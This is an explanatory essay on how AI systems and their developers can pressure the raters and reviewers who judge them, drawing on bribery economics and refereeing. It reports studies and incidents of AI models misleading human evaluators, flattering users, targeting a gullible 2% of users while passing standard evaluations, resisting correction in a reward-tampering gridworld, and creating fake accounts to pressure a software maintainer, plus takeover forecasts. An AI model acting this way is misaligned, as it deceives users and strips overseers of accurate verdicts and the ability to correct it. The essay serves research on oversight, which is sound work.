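# How AI systems and their developers can pressure the people who judge them, and what refereeing scandals teach about defences

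## Adjudicators, verdicts and the reasons to press a judge

In sport, accounting, the training of artificial intelligence and many other activities, one person's judgement decides whether somebody else has succeeded. A football referee who awards a penalty in the last minute of the season can save a club from relegation. A worker reads two answers from a chatbot and marks one as better, and a company uses that mark, with many others, to adjust how the chatbot answers everyone else. In both cases, another party wants a favourable verdict and can get it either by doing better work or by influencing the person who judges.

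An *adjudicator* is a person whose verdict decides whether an outcome counts as success, such as a referee, an auditor, a reviewer, or a reporter whose account settles a bet. The *verdict* may be a ruling, a score, a label or a written report. The chatbot worker is a *rater*, a paid worker or ordinary user whose judgement of an AI system's output helps to train or rank it. An *optimiser* is anything that works to obtain a favourable verdict. Clubs, gamblers, companies and AI systems can all be optimisers. An AI system's *developer*, the company or person that builds or runs it, is also an optimiser, because it gains when people judge the system well. It has means that the system may lack, such as a payroll and a legal department.

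### What counts as pressure

*Pressure* is any attempt to change a verdict by influencing the adjudicator instead of changing the quality of the thing being judged. It differs from deception and from tampering with the record, which can also produce undeserved results. A striker who dives deceives the referee about what happened on the pitch, and a better camera angle would correct the mistake. A club secretary who alters the score on the match report afterwards doesn't influence the referee at all. In AI, the equivalents are code that looks correct but isn't, and a model that edits the file holding its own test results. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Better evidence helps against deception and a secure record helps against tampering, but neither helps against a referee who saw the play clearly and took money to ignore it.

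The law does not always separate misleading a judge from coercing one. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Improper Influence on Conduct of Audits* (2003) forbids company officers and directors to "coerce, manipulate, mislead, or fraudulently influence" the auditor of their accounts. The rule also covers attempts that fail, and the regulator's list of examples is a good guide to how people press a judge.

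Payment is the most obvious way to press a judge. Besides bribes, the SEC listed offers of a future job and of contracts for non-audit work, either of which can reach an auditor without a cash payment. Threats give an adjudicator reason to fear reaching an unfavourable verdict. The SEC also listed blackmail, physical threats and threats to cancel the audit firm's contract.

Controlling appointments and careers is a less visible way to press a judge. The SEC's example is a company that tries to have an audit partner removed because the partner objects to its accounting. In football the same power belongs to the *referee designator*, the official or committee that decides which referee takes which match. This kind of pressure is hard to police. The SEC acknowledged that companies may have many legitimate reasons to replace the people on an audit, and that replacing them does not by itself break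 the rule. Whether a replacement is improper depends on its purpose, which outsiders rarely see.

The remaining channel, persuasion, is the hardest to define, because arguing with an adjudicator is often proper. The SEC added that it did not intend to punish people who actively debate accounting questions. A captain who tells the referee that the ball crossed the line is offering evidence, while ten players shouting in the referee's face are not. A chatbot that compliments a user's taste just before the user rates its answer isn't offering evidence either. A fair test for improper persuasion is whether the same words would help bad work as much as good work.

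### How a person's verdict trains an AI system

An *AI agent* is a system, usually built around a language model, that works on a task over many steps with little supervision, using tools such as a web browser, a code editor or an email account. It can use these tools to write to a reviewer or publish something about that person. A chatbot without such tools can influence people only through its answers.

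Human verdicts also affect a system earlier, while developers are still training it. In *reinforcement learning*, a system receives a number called the *reward* for its behaviour and is adjusted to make high-reward behaviour more frequent. The rules of chess can supply the reward, but no rule supplies one for a tactful letter or a clear explanation, so *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) derives it from people's preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic recipe in three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. Next, they collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model. Finally, they have the language model generate answers, score those answers with the reward model, and adjust the language model towards higher scores.

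Developers use a *reward model* largely to save money. Having people score every answer would cost too much, so developers collect a limited number of human comparisons and train a second language model, the reward model, to predict them, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes. They can repeat the process by collecting new comparisons of the updated system's answers and using them to refine the reward model.

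A common formula for this step is the Bradley–Terry model, one of the statistical tools that Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, connect with RLHF. Each answer gets a score r, and the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

When the scores are equal, the formula predicts an even split, and when A leads by two points, it predicts that A wins about 88% of the time. These predictions are based only on the choices people made, not on whether an answer is true or useful, and Liu and colleagues describe that feedback as noisy, subjective and heterogeneous.

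RLHF is now one part of how developers finish training a language model. Lambert describes it alongside reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer and there is no person to flatter. Developers also use AI models in place of some human raters. Human preferences still matter most for style and other qualities that are hard to quantify, where there is little to check a verdict against.

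### A model of the bargain

Payment is the easiest of the four channels to quantify. Economists have long done so, and *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974) is a usual starting point. A simple model has an outsider and an official.

The outsider gains G from a favourable verdict. Pressure raises the chance of that verdict by q, which is normally less than one, since even a bribed referee cannot make the striker score the penalty. With probability p somebody detects the deal, and detection costs the outsider F. The outsider will therefore pay up to qG − pF. An official who gets caught loses future career earnings W and suffers a sanction S, so the official accepts only a payment above p(W + S). A deal is possible when the first figure exceeds the second, or, after rearranging, when

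p < qG / (F + W + S).

In an invented case, a favourable verdict is worth 300,000 to the outsider, and pressure raises the chance of getting one by 0.4. Detection would cost the outsider 200,000, and the official could lose 600,000 in earnings and sanctions combined.

| Chance of detection (p) | Outsider pays up to | Official accepts above | Deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100,000 | 60,000 | Yes |
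| 0.15 | 90,000 | 90,000 | Break-even |
| 0.20 | 80,000 | 120,000 | No |

A higher chance of detection lowers the offer and raises the judge's asking price, so a fairly modest increase, from one in ten to one in five, is enough to prevent a deal here.

The asking price also depends heavily on the career term, W. Suppose that 400,000 of the official's 600,000 is future earnings. If the official is about to retire, W drops to zero, the asking price at p = 0.2 falls from 120,000 to 40,000, and a deal becomes possible again. The same reasoning suggests that a casual rater, who may have no career in rating to protect, would be cheaper to win over than an elite referee. Dividing the decision among several adjudicators makes a deal harder to reach. If pressing one of them raises the chance of success by only 0.1, the outsider at p = 0.1 will pay no more than 10,000, and the official still wants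 60,000.

Becker and Stigler's own version differs in one detail, which is that the official forfeits the bribe when caught. In the notation of Olken, in *Corruption Lecture*, teaching slides from an MIT course, an official with wage w, an outside wage v and a bribe offer b is indifferent when

w − v = b(1 − p) / p.

To deter the official, the job must be worth more than the alternative by nine times the bribe if the chance of detection is 10%, but only four times if it is 20%. In the invented case, this raises the official's asking price to about 67,000 at 10% detection and 150,000 at 20%, so the deal still goes ahead at the lower rate and fails at the higher one.

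Real officials fit this picture tolerably well, on the evidence that Olken collects. In his own field experiment in Indonesia, some villages that were building roads learned in advance that government auditors would certainly come, when the usual chance of an audit was 4%. The share of spending that could not be matched to materials and labour fell from about 28% to 19%. Auditors reported problems in 90% of the villages they visited, but most were lapses of procedure, such as missing receipts, that would not support a prosecution. So p in the model has to mean the chance of being caught and facing consequences, which can be low even when an audit is certain. The audits also led to more hiring of officials' relatives, which the auditors did not examine.

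Higher pay seems to deter corruption only when there is some chance of detection, as the product p(W + S) implies, and it may add little when monitoring is intense. Olken's example is a 1996 crackdown on corruption in the hospitals of Buenos Aires, where researchers compared the prices that procurement officers paid for identical supplies. Prices fell by about 15% while monitoring was most intense. Higher wages were associated with lower prices only in the following months, when monitoring had eased but not stopped.

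Olken also drops the assumption that p is fixed. If corrupt officials do not report one another, detection becomes less likely as corruption spreads, and the same wage can then sustain either a mostly honest service or a mostly corrupt one. A temporary crackdown could therefore have permanent effects. Olken and Pande (2012), in *Corruption in Developing Countries*, find robust evidence that corruption responds to incentives, but also that the effects of reforms often weaken as officials find other ways to profit.

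### Threats, loyalty and systems that do not calculate

So far, refusing a bribe has left the official no worse off than before. Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella (2006) drop that assumption in *Plata o Plomo?*, whose title is Spanish for "silver or lead", the choice that drug cartels offered Colombian judges. In their model, an official who faces a cost c for acting corruptly and a punishment t for refusing will accept any bribe of at least c − t. Threats therefore make bribes smaller and corruption more frequent, because groups that could not afford the full bribe can afford the reduced one. In the invented case at p = 0.2, a threat that the official would pay 50,000 to avoid lowers the bribe he will accept from 120,000 to 70,000. The outsider will pay up to 80,000, so the deal becomes possible again, provided the threat itself costs less than the remaining 10,000.

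Threats can take very little effort, since the person making them has to carry out the punishment only when the target refuses. Dal Bó and colleagues cite the FARC guerrillas, who in June 2002 demanded the resignation of 463 Colombian mayors. Two months later, two mayors were dead and 222 of the 463 had resigned. Dal Bó and colleagues also count nonviolent methods, such as lawsuits and smear campaigns in the press, as threats of the same type.

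Evidence from Italy complicates the advice to pay officials well. In *Plata y Plomo*, Pulejo and Querubín (2023) studied Italian municipalities, where mayors and other executives earn 28.6% more once the population passes 5,000. The better-paid officials were more likely to prevent corruption in public contracts. They were also 6.3 percentage points more likely to suffer a criminal attack than officials in towns just below the threshold, according to the American Economic Association's summary, *Curbing the influence of criminals on public officials* (2026). It seems that some criminal groups turned to intimidation when they could no longer bribe officials.

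The model also leaves out loyalty and conscience. *The Sports Bribery Act*, by Holden and Rodenberg, includes a term for how an athlete feels about cheating, and for some people that term presumably outweighs any realistic offer. Feelings can also help the outsider. In an experiment with 740 students in Munich, run by the economists Ulrike Malmendier and Klaus Schmidt, some students chose between two products for a client, played by another student. Before choosing, some of them received a small gift from one of the sellers. The gift came with no conditions and they knew its purpose, but they still tended to favour the giver. A gift three times as large worked less well, according to the AEA's *You owe me* (2017). Students in a laboratory game may behave differently from referees, but the result conflicts with the bribery model, under which a larger payment should never work less well than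 a smaller one.

The model also assumes an optimiser that can compare a gain with a risk. A company can do that, and a large enough fine gives it a reason to stop. A language model in training does not have to make that comparison. If raters score flattering answers higher than plain ones, training makes flattery more frequent, even if no person or system decided to flatter. This is one route to *feedback tampering*, in which an AI system influences the people who give its feedback so that the feedback becomes more favourable. Detection and fines, the p and F of the model, do not discourage it in training unless a detected case lowers the reward.

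## Why training on human verdicts can reward influence over the judge

Flattery can spread during training because the score that drives the training reflects both an answer's quality and its effect on the rater. An answer a has true quality V(a), and the rater who reads it is in a state h, which covers her beliefs, mood and interests. Reading the answer can change that state, so her verdict is J(a, h(a)). A more accurate answer raises the verdict through V. An answer that leaves her feeling clever, or fond of the system, raises it through h, even if the answer is no more accurate.

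Let a₀ be the system's ordinary answer and h₀ the rater's state after reading it. When the system gives some other answer a, the change in its score has two parts:

quality gain = J(a, h₀) − J(a₀, h₀)

influence gain = J(a, h(a)) − J(a, h₀)

Training raises the average of J(a, h(a)), the rater's verdict on answer a when reading it has put her in state h(a). This average reflects only the combined effect of changing the answer and changing the rater's state. To separate the two effects, a developer would need the same rater's verdict on the new answer in her old state, but she can't return to that state after reading a compliment.

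In an invented example, raters approve of a system's ordinary answers 60% of the time, its careful answers 70% of the time and its ingratiating answers 75% of the time. Careful answers have had their facts checked. Ingratiating answers have not, but they praise the rater's question. At first, 90% of the answers are ordinary, 9% are careful and 1% are ingratiating. Each round of training multiplies each kind's share by its approval rate, then rescales the shares to total 100%. Real training algorithms are more complicated, but they also favour the kinds of answer that raters approve of more often.

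| Round | Ordinary | Careful | Ingratiating | Average approval | Approval from uninfluenced raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 63.7% | 29.7% | 6.6% | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| 30 | 5.0% | 50.5% | 44.5% | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.1% | 22.2% | 77.7% | 0.74 | 0.62 |

Average approval keeps rising, so a developer who watched only that column would miss the eventual decline in quality. Quality, measured here by what uninfluenced raters would say, improves for about two dozen rounds and then declines. After enough further rounds, almost every answer is ingratiating and quality falls to 0.60, slightly below where it started.

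Training can make a model ingratiating even if it has no wish to please. The first ingratiating answers could be accidents, or habits of phrasing picked up from polite text on the internet, and they become more common only because they scored well. A reward model can extend the effect. If people preferred ingratiating answers in the comparisons used to train it, it will score such answers highly, and the language model can then be trained on those scores for a long time without a person reading any more answers.

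Developers can't solve this by penalising every change in the rater's state. A clear explanation also changes her beliefs, and it ought to.

### What causal diagrams show

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) analyse this problem formally in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. They study agents that interfere with the process that produces their reward instead of doing the task. An agent might rewrite the program that computes the reward, or tamper with the feedback that shapes that program, for example by persuading the person who gives it or by avoiding correction.

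Their running example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward program mistakenly starts by giving +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. If the agent passes the user's square, the user corrects the values. Other squares let the agent flip the values itself. A standard reward-maximising agent does best by setting both values to +1 and collecting both rocks and diamonds.

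To find such incentives in general, Everitt and colleagues draw *causal influence diagrams*. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the reward, and circles for everything else that matters, with arrows from causes to effects. Influencing something can be a means to reward only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward. For a system that raters judge, there are two such paths:

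answer → quality → verdict → reward

answer → rater's state → verdict → reward

A diagram can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists. If no path runs through the rater's state, the system can't gain by influencing her. If a path does, the system might gain, but the rater could also be so disciplined that her mood never affects her score. It takes experiments to find out how far real raters fall short of that discipline.

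Whether the path exists depends partly on how developers define the objective. *Agent Incentives* (2021) considers a content recommendation system that is rewarded for clicks. The system can gain by changing users' opinions, since this may produce more clicks. If developers instead reward the clicks they would predict from the user's original opinions, the path through opinions disappears, and the system still has reason to offer things the user wants. In the notation above, they would score J(a, h₀) instead of J(a, h(a)). This is difficult because it requires knowing what the person would have done without being influenced.

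Whether an agent resists correction also depends on whether it takes future corrections into account when it plans. Everitt and colleagues consider an agent that judges its plans by its present reward function and foresees that a correction would change its later behaviour. It has a reason to prevent the correction, so in the grid it avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. An agent that plans as if no correction will ever come has no such reason, so it doesn't avoid the user and ends up gathering diamonds.

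These results assume that what the user really wants stays fixed. A post on the forum LessWrong, *an investigation into when agents may be incentivized to …*, drops that assumption and lets the agent's arguments change the user's beliefs. Most of the designs that removed the incentive to tamper with the reward function then leave an incentive to manipulate the user. In the post's example, an AI chief executive has shareholders who would accept lower profits if they learned the company was contributing to global warming. The system can protect its current objective by showing them false emissions data. The argument is a sketch, without experiments, but it identifies a real gap, because raters do change their minds.

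Giving the human judge an AI assistant, which researchers call scalable oversight, doesn't seem to be enough either. According to *reward hacking from a causal perspective*, the diagrams for that arrangement still show an incentive to deceive or manipulate the human.

### When influence counts as manipulation

Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) argue in *Alignment of Language Agents* that a system can be unsafe even if it only produces text, partly because language is so effective at changing a person's judgement. They call a system's communication manipulative if a person responds in a way that benefits the system because the message bypassed her rational deliberation, because it left her with a faulty mental state such as a false belief, or because the system penalises her for not complying. Their examples include compliments, guilt-tripping and a threat to stop talking to her.

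The definition does not require intent. "Benefit" can mean a higher reward in training, which developers can measure, whereas nobody can reliably read a system's intentions. The definition also leaves out accidents, such as an odd remark that unsettles a rater and earns nothing. The ingratiating answers in the example meet the definition if the praise worked by bypassing the rater's judgement. Kenton and colleagues admit that a good deal of harmless material would also meet it, including stories that play on the emotions.

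*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) separates four criteria that definitions of manipulation combine in different ways. An *incentive* exists if influencing people raises the system's reward in training. The system has *intent* if it makes sense to describe it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects its objective, whether or not it is conscious. *Covertness* is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. One proposed test for *harm* is whether she would have been better off if the system had not acted as it did.

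A system with an incentive to influence its judge may never learn how if it has too little data or training. Carroll and colleagues use the term "intent" only for systems that reliably act on the incentive. Manipulation can also appear without any incentive, when a model imitates manipulative text written by people.

The ingratiating answers meet the incentive criterion, which doesn't require intent. They are partly covert, since the rater sees the praise but may not notice how it affected her score. Harm is harder to judge, because the rater has lost nothing and may have enjoyed the exchange, while later users get a less accurate system. A bribed referee also gains from the bribe. A test of harm therefore has to count damage to the verdict as well as to the person influenced, or it will miss the typical case of feedback tampering.

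### Isolated ratings and long relationships

One reasonable objection is that a paid rater who compares two anonymous answers for a few minutes, and never meets either system again, gives them very little opportunity to influence her. Her beliefs will hardly change, and neither system can benefit later from her goodwill. Carroll and colleagues similarly point out that a recommender system cannot get a user addicted in a single step.

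A training procedure that Anthropic has described strengthens the objection. In each round, Anthropic collected feedback on one model and then trained a new model from scratch. The model that influenced the raters was not the one that benefited, and the LessWrong post concludes that this removes the incentive to tamper with beliefs.

The objection is strong against long-term scheming but weaker against simple selection. A compliment can sway a rater within one answer, just as a single small gift swayed the students in the Munich experiment. A new model trained on the same choices will still learn what pleased the raters, no matter which earlier model wrote the answers.

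Many raters are also ordinary users, who may talk to the same assistant every day for months. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations has far more information and opportunity to influence them than one giving a single anonymous answer. If each conversation raises a user's later approval by only 0.01 and the effect lasts, the gain after fifteen conversations matches that of the ingratiating answers, though no single message would look odd to a reviewer. Training will reinforce this pattern only if the early conversations get credit for the later approval. That can happen if the score covers the whole series of conversations, or if the developer runs two versions for several months and keeps the one that users rate more highly.

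*REALab* (2020), which describes a platform for studying tampering, treats influence over the user's feedback as normal for a personal assistant. Users may come to approve actions they would have rejected before the system influenced them. Most reinforcement learning experiments of the time did not let the agent affect its feedback, so they could not have revealed the problem.

### From raters to the people who approve and report

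A chatbot that flatters its raters is a worse product. It would be more serious if a system won over the people who decide whether to release it, how much access to give it, or whether to report a fault. Alongside feedback tampering, Kenton and colleagues raise the possibility that a system could persuade a human gatekeeper to let it use the internet freely or control physical equipment.

There is strong evidence that training can reward models for influencing their raters, and in experiments some models have learned to do so. Several more steps would have to follow before this led to a catastrophe, and the evidence for the later steps is weaker.

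The idea that the same behaviour would extend to other adjudicators is partly conjecture. But the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reports that in July 2026, during its cybersecurity tests, a model called Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, whose approval it needed, into accepting the code. No real-world harm followed. The maintainer was neither a rater nor a safety official, and the incident alone doesn't show that training on human ratings was the cause.

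A system might win over enough approvers to change an important decision, though this is conjecture. Splitting a decision among several people may protect less well against persuasion than against bribery, because a system can write to ten people almost as easily as to one.

If a system did succeed in influencing its judges, the mistake might last. Companies usually correct a faulty product because somebody complains, but here the fault would be the system's influence over the people who ought to complain. Wider access would then give it more ways to influence them. This loop is plausible, but it too is conjecture.

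The last step, from a system that nobody corrects to one that nobody can stop, is the most speculative. It probably requires systems that plan and are much more capable than their overseers. Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF, described what this might look like in a lecture covered in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026). A system working against a government could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against each other. If the government then tried to shut it down, the public might not be able to tell whether AI, the government or a technology company was to blame.

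### Christiano's warning and the sceptics

Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*, Forbes Australia). He meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in control, and that a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one trying to stop the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). A few days later, he told Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*) that the risk over the next year was nearer 10% than 1%, and said that he was speaking as a private citizen.

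Field reports that Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who hosts the lectures, called RLHF a "temporary band-aid, not a cure". They objected that developers who train systems this way reward them for a high score and not for helping people. Christiano gave the Mythos 5 incident, including its fake accounts, as an example of where this leads. Patel writes that Christiano expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models but thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

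Christiano's percentages are personal judgements, and the incident supports them only in part. It shows that a model will pressure a human who is blocking it, but not that models could defeat every institution that might stop them. He also wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is better, though he admits that few people share this view (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

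Sceptics reject the view of AI that the last step depends on. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies without being anything like a separate species, and they object to treating it as a highly autonomous, potentially superintelligent entity. If they are right, an AI system winning over a safety reviewer would be a serious failure of oversight, but other people could still discover and reverse it. However, their essay appeared well before the hundreds of mathematical results from AI systems that helped change Christiano's mind.

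Ball goes further in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calling AI extinction a story imposed by the AI industry itself. That may explain some of the publicity, but it does not affect whether training rewards influence. A call for AI companies to stop improving their algorithms would also be a strange way to promote them.

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, points out that forecasts of imminent superintelligence combine a claim about where AI is heading with a claim about how fast and how far it will go. Likewise, someone can accept that training rewards influence over raters, and worry about the people who approve AI systems, without believing that a takeover is likely within three years.

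## Experiments in which models learned to win over their raters

To find out how strongly training acts on the incentive to please raters, researchers have trained models to win approval on tasks with a known right answer, then checked whether approval and correctness rose together. How far we can trust a result depends on who gave the approval, and in several of these studies it was another AI model playing the part of a person.

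### Paid evaluators with a time limit

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test on real people, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote code to solve a contest-style problem. Readers with no time limit had already determined the right answers to the reading questions, and the programming problems had an average of 34 automatic tests each.

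For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two models. They had too little human data to train a reward model for programming, so they imitated how people check programs. In a pilot, evaluators mostly wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests in the set. This reward correlated with people's verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as different people's verdicts correlated with one another (0.63).

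Human evaluators then judged outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task. They didn't know which model had produced which output, and they earned more for correct verdicts. For the reading task, thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per answer and could see the passage. For the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per program and could run it.

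| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Mistaken verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The last column gives the *false positive rate* for only the questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the mix of right and wrong answers can't explain the rise. With the reward model trained on judgements of arguments, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time on these questions.

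The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, which suggests that laziness didn't cause their mistakes. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more mistakes on the trained model's work, so the result didn't come from a few gullible people.

The reading model invented evidence both before and after training, but evaluators found the later inventions more convincing, and its arguments no longer contradicted themselves halfway through. After training, the programs were harder to follow and contained fewer of the mistakes that people look for first. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set. The evaluator caught the error in the earlier model's program for the same problem, which passed 58% of the full set.

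Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward given only for correct answers to reading questions and programs that passed every test. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate grew much less than with the flawed reward. Evaluators often said they were unsure about the reading answers, because this training had not made the explanations persuasive. The comparison is the study's best evidence that the flawed reward, rather than RLHF's optimisation method alone, caused the misleading outputs.

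Much of this is more deception than pressure, though the reading arguments come closer to improper persuasion because the same fluent argument can support a wrong answer as well as a right one. None of it was aimed at a particular evaluator, since the models had no information about individual evaluators.

### The missing story

Wen and colleagues presented their result as a product of ordinary, well-meant training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to build on the experiment but ended up disputing that claim in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* When they reran the code for the reading task, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of its answers.

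They traced this to the software, which cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens (words or fragments of words), though the average passage was about 5,000 tokens long. They estimated that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough text to answer the question. The reward model didn't see the passage at all. In most examples, then, the model couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't check it, so training could improve little except how convincing the answers sounded.

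Chandna and colleagues then repaired the setup that used Chatbot Arena votes. They gave the full story to both models, switched to a newer base model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original setup it had stayed at around 50%.

The repair covers only one of the three settings, and the critics did not repeat the study with human evaluators. It also changed several things at once. When they kept the newer model but removed the text again, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text can't be the whole explanation. In the programming task, they found the software had truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and capped the length of the answers, which may have favoured dense, unreadable code. They would still be somewhat surprised if this accounted for most of the programming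 result.

Wen's team replied in the LessWrong version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They say that many companies without a frontier lab's computing resources may also have to cut their inputs, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. The second point is somewhat persuasive, because real raters often lack that time. But the original paper mentioned neither choice, so a reader would have assumed the setup was normal.

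Nobody disputes that the 45 evaluators approved more wrong outputs after the model's training, but the inference from this result to ordinary RLHF now looks weak, at least for the reading task. In both the comparison run and the critics' repair, accuracy rose once the reward could depend on the truth. The danger is therefore greatest on tasks where raters can't check the work, and those are often the tasks where developers have no automatic check and need raters most.

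### Simulated users and the manipulable 2%

Unlike paid evaluators, ordinary users reveal a good deal about themselves in conversation. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when users' approval becomes the reward. Carroll, a joint first author, later co-wrote the critique of Wen's experiment.

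The experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model that initially behaved well in almost all of the test settings. In each round, the model talked with users played by language models, who rated it thumbs up or thumbs down, and it was then trained on those ratings. Some users were tempted by a harmful habit and talked to a therapy-style chatbot. Others asked for a booking that then failed, wanted advice on whether to try something risky, or raised political questions.

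At first, bad behaviour could win good feedback from every simulated user. Within a few rounds the chatbot was encouraging harmful habits, telling customers that failed bookings had gone through, leaving out the drawbacks of risky choices and agreeing with extreme political opinions. This is perhaps unsurprising, since the researchers had built users who would reward such behaviour, but it shows that the earlier safety training gave little protection against that incentive.

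In the more informative experiment, the researchers made most users in the therapy setting independent-minded and a minority gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Only the minority rewarded the model for encouraging their harmful habits. Even when they made up just 2% of users, training produced a model that encouraged those habits in them and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Treating everyone alike would have lost the approval of one group, so a model earned the highest reward by telling the groups apart. The result held even when the users' descriptions didn't call them gullible.

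Standard evaluations mostly missed this. Williams and colleagues ran their trained models through published tests for toxicity and for *sycophancy*, the tendency to please or agree with a user rather than be accurate. Even models trained entirely on manipulable users often showed no change in their scores. In the 2% version, the differences from the original model disappeared.

Spot checks could also miss this behaviour. If a model misbehaves with only 2% of users, a reviewer who reads 50 conversations chosen at random has a 36% chance of seeing no misconduct (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). A benchmark whose questions contain no personal details may never trigger the behaviour, however many questions it has.

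The researchers also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. The model almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had said. Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", and they caution that the written reasoning may not reflect how the model produces its answers. A developer who searched that reasoning for an admission of bad intent would usually not have found one.

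Larger models, up to 27 billion parameters, also picked up harmful behaviour. But all the users were simulated, and the researchers describe the simulated feedback as unrepresentative in some settings. They defended the work partly by citing Wen's study as evidence that real people respond in a similar way, but that support is weaker since Carroll and his co-authors criticised the reading experiment in detail. The researchers also did not confirm the fear about long relationships, because training in exploratory runs of up to ten steps was too unstable to produce more harm than conversations of one or two steps did.

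Unless they hold the conversations themselves, paid raters are probably harder to win over than these users, because a model can learn only tricks that work on raters in general.

### The GPT-4o update

A case the following spring involved thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions, according to the company's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In response, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

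The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. In its early assessment, OpenAI judged that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs data probably increased the sycophancy further, since users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer. In some cases ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also increased it, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

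Some of OpenAI's expert testers said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the model had scored well on the company's prepared evaluations, none of which tracked sycophancy for release decisions. It had also done well in an *A/B test*, in which a small share of users try the new version and the developer compares their reactions with everyone else's. OpenAI released the update because those users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

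OpenAI's A/B tests also measure thumbs ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The company was therefore relying on users' approval both to train the model and to decide whether the training had worked. If the fault lay in what users approve of, these tests were poorly suited to detecting it. The testers, who judged the model against the company's written standards and their own sense of how it ought to behave, came closer to finding the fault.

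This is the clearest case from a deployed product, with real users and no artificial task, but the evidence is OpenAI's own account. OpenAI released several changes at once and reports no comparison with the same update without the thumbs data, so we can't tell how much of the flattery that data caused.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) offers broader evidence from a different product, Anthropic's Claude. The researchers used automated tools to classify 1.5 million conversations by "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would leave the user with false beliefs, value judgements that were not her own, or actions at odds with her values. Examples include confirming a user's belief that others are persecuting her, and writing all of a user's romantic messages, which she then sends word for word. Severe cases were rare. The most common severe kind, distortion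 of a user's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

Among conversations on which users left feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. A preference model explicitly trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes preferred the more disempowering reply. Training on such ratings without correction would therefore tend to reward some of these conversations.

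The Claude data are observational and don't show that any training run had this effect. People who click thumbs up or down may differ from those who don't, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some users may want to defer to somebody. Someone may also be grateful for a ready-made reply to an awkward message but regret it a week later, when the rating is already in the dataset.

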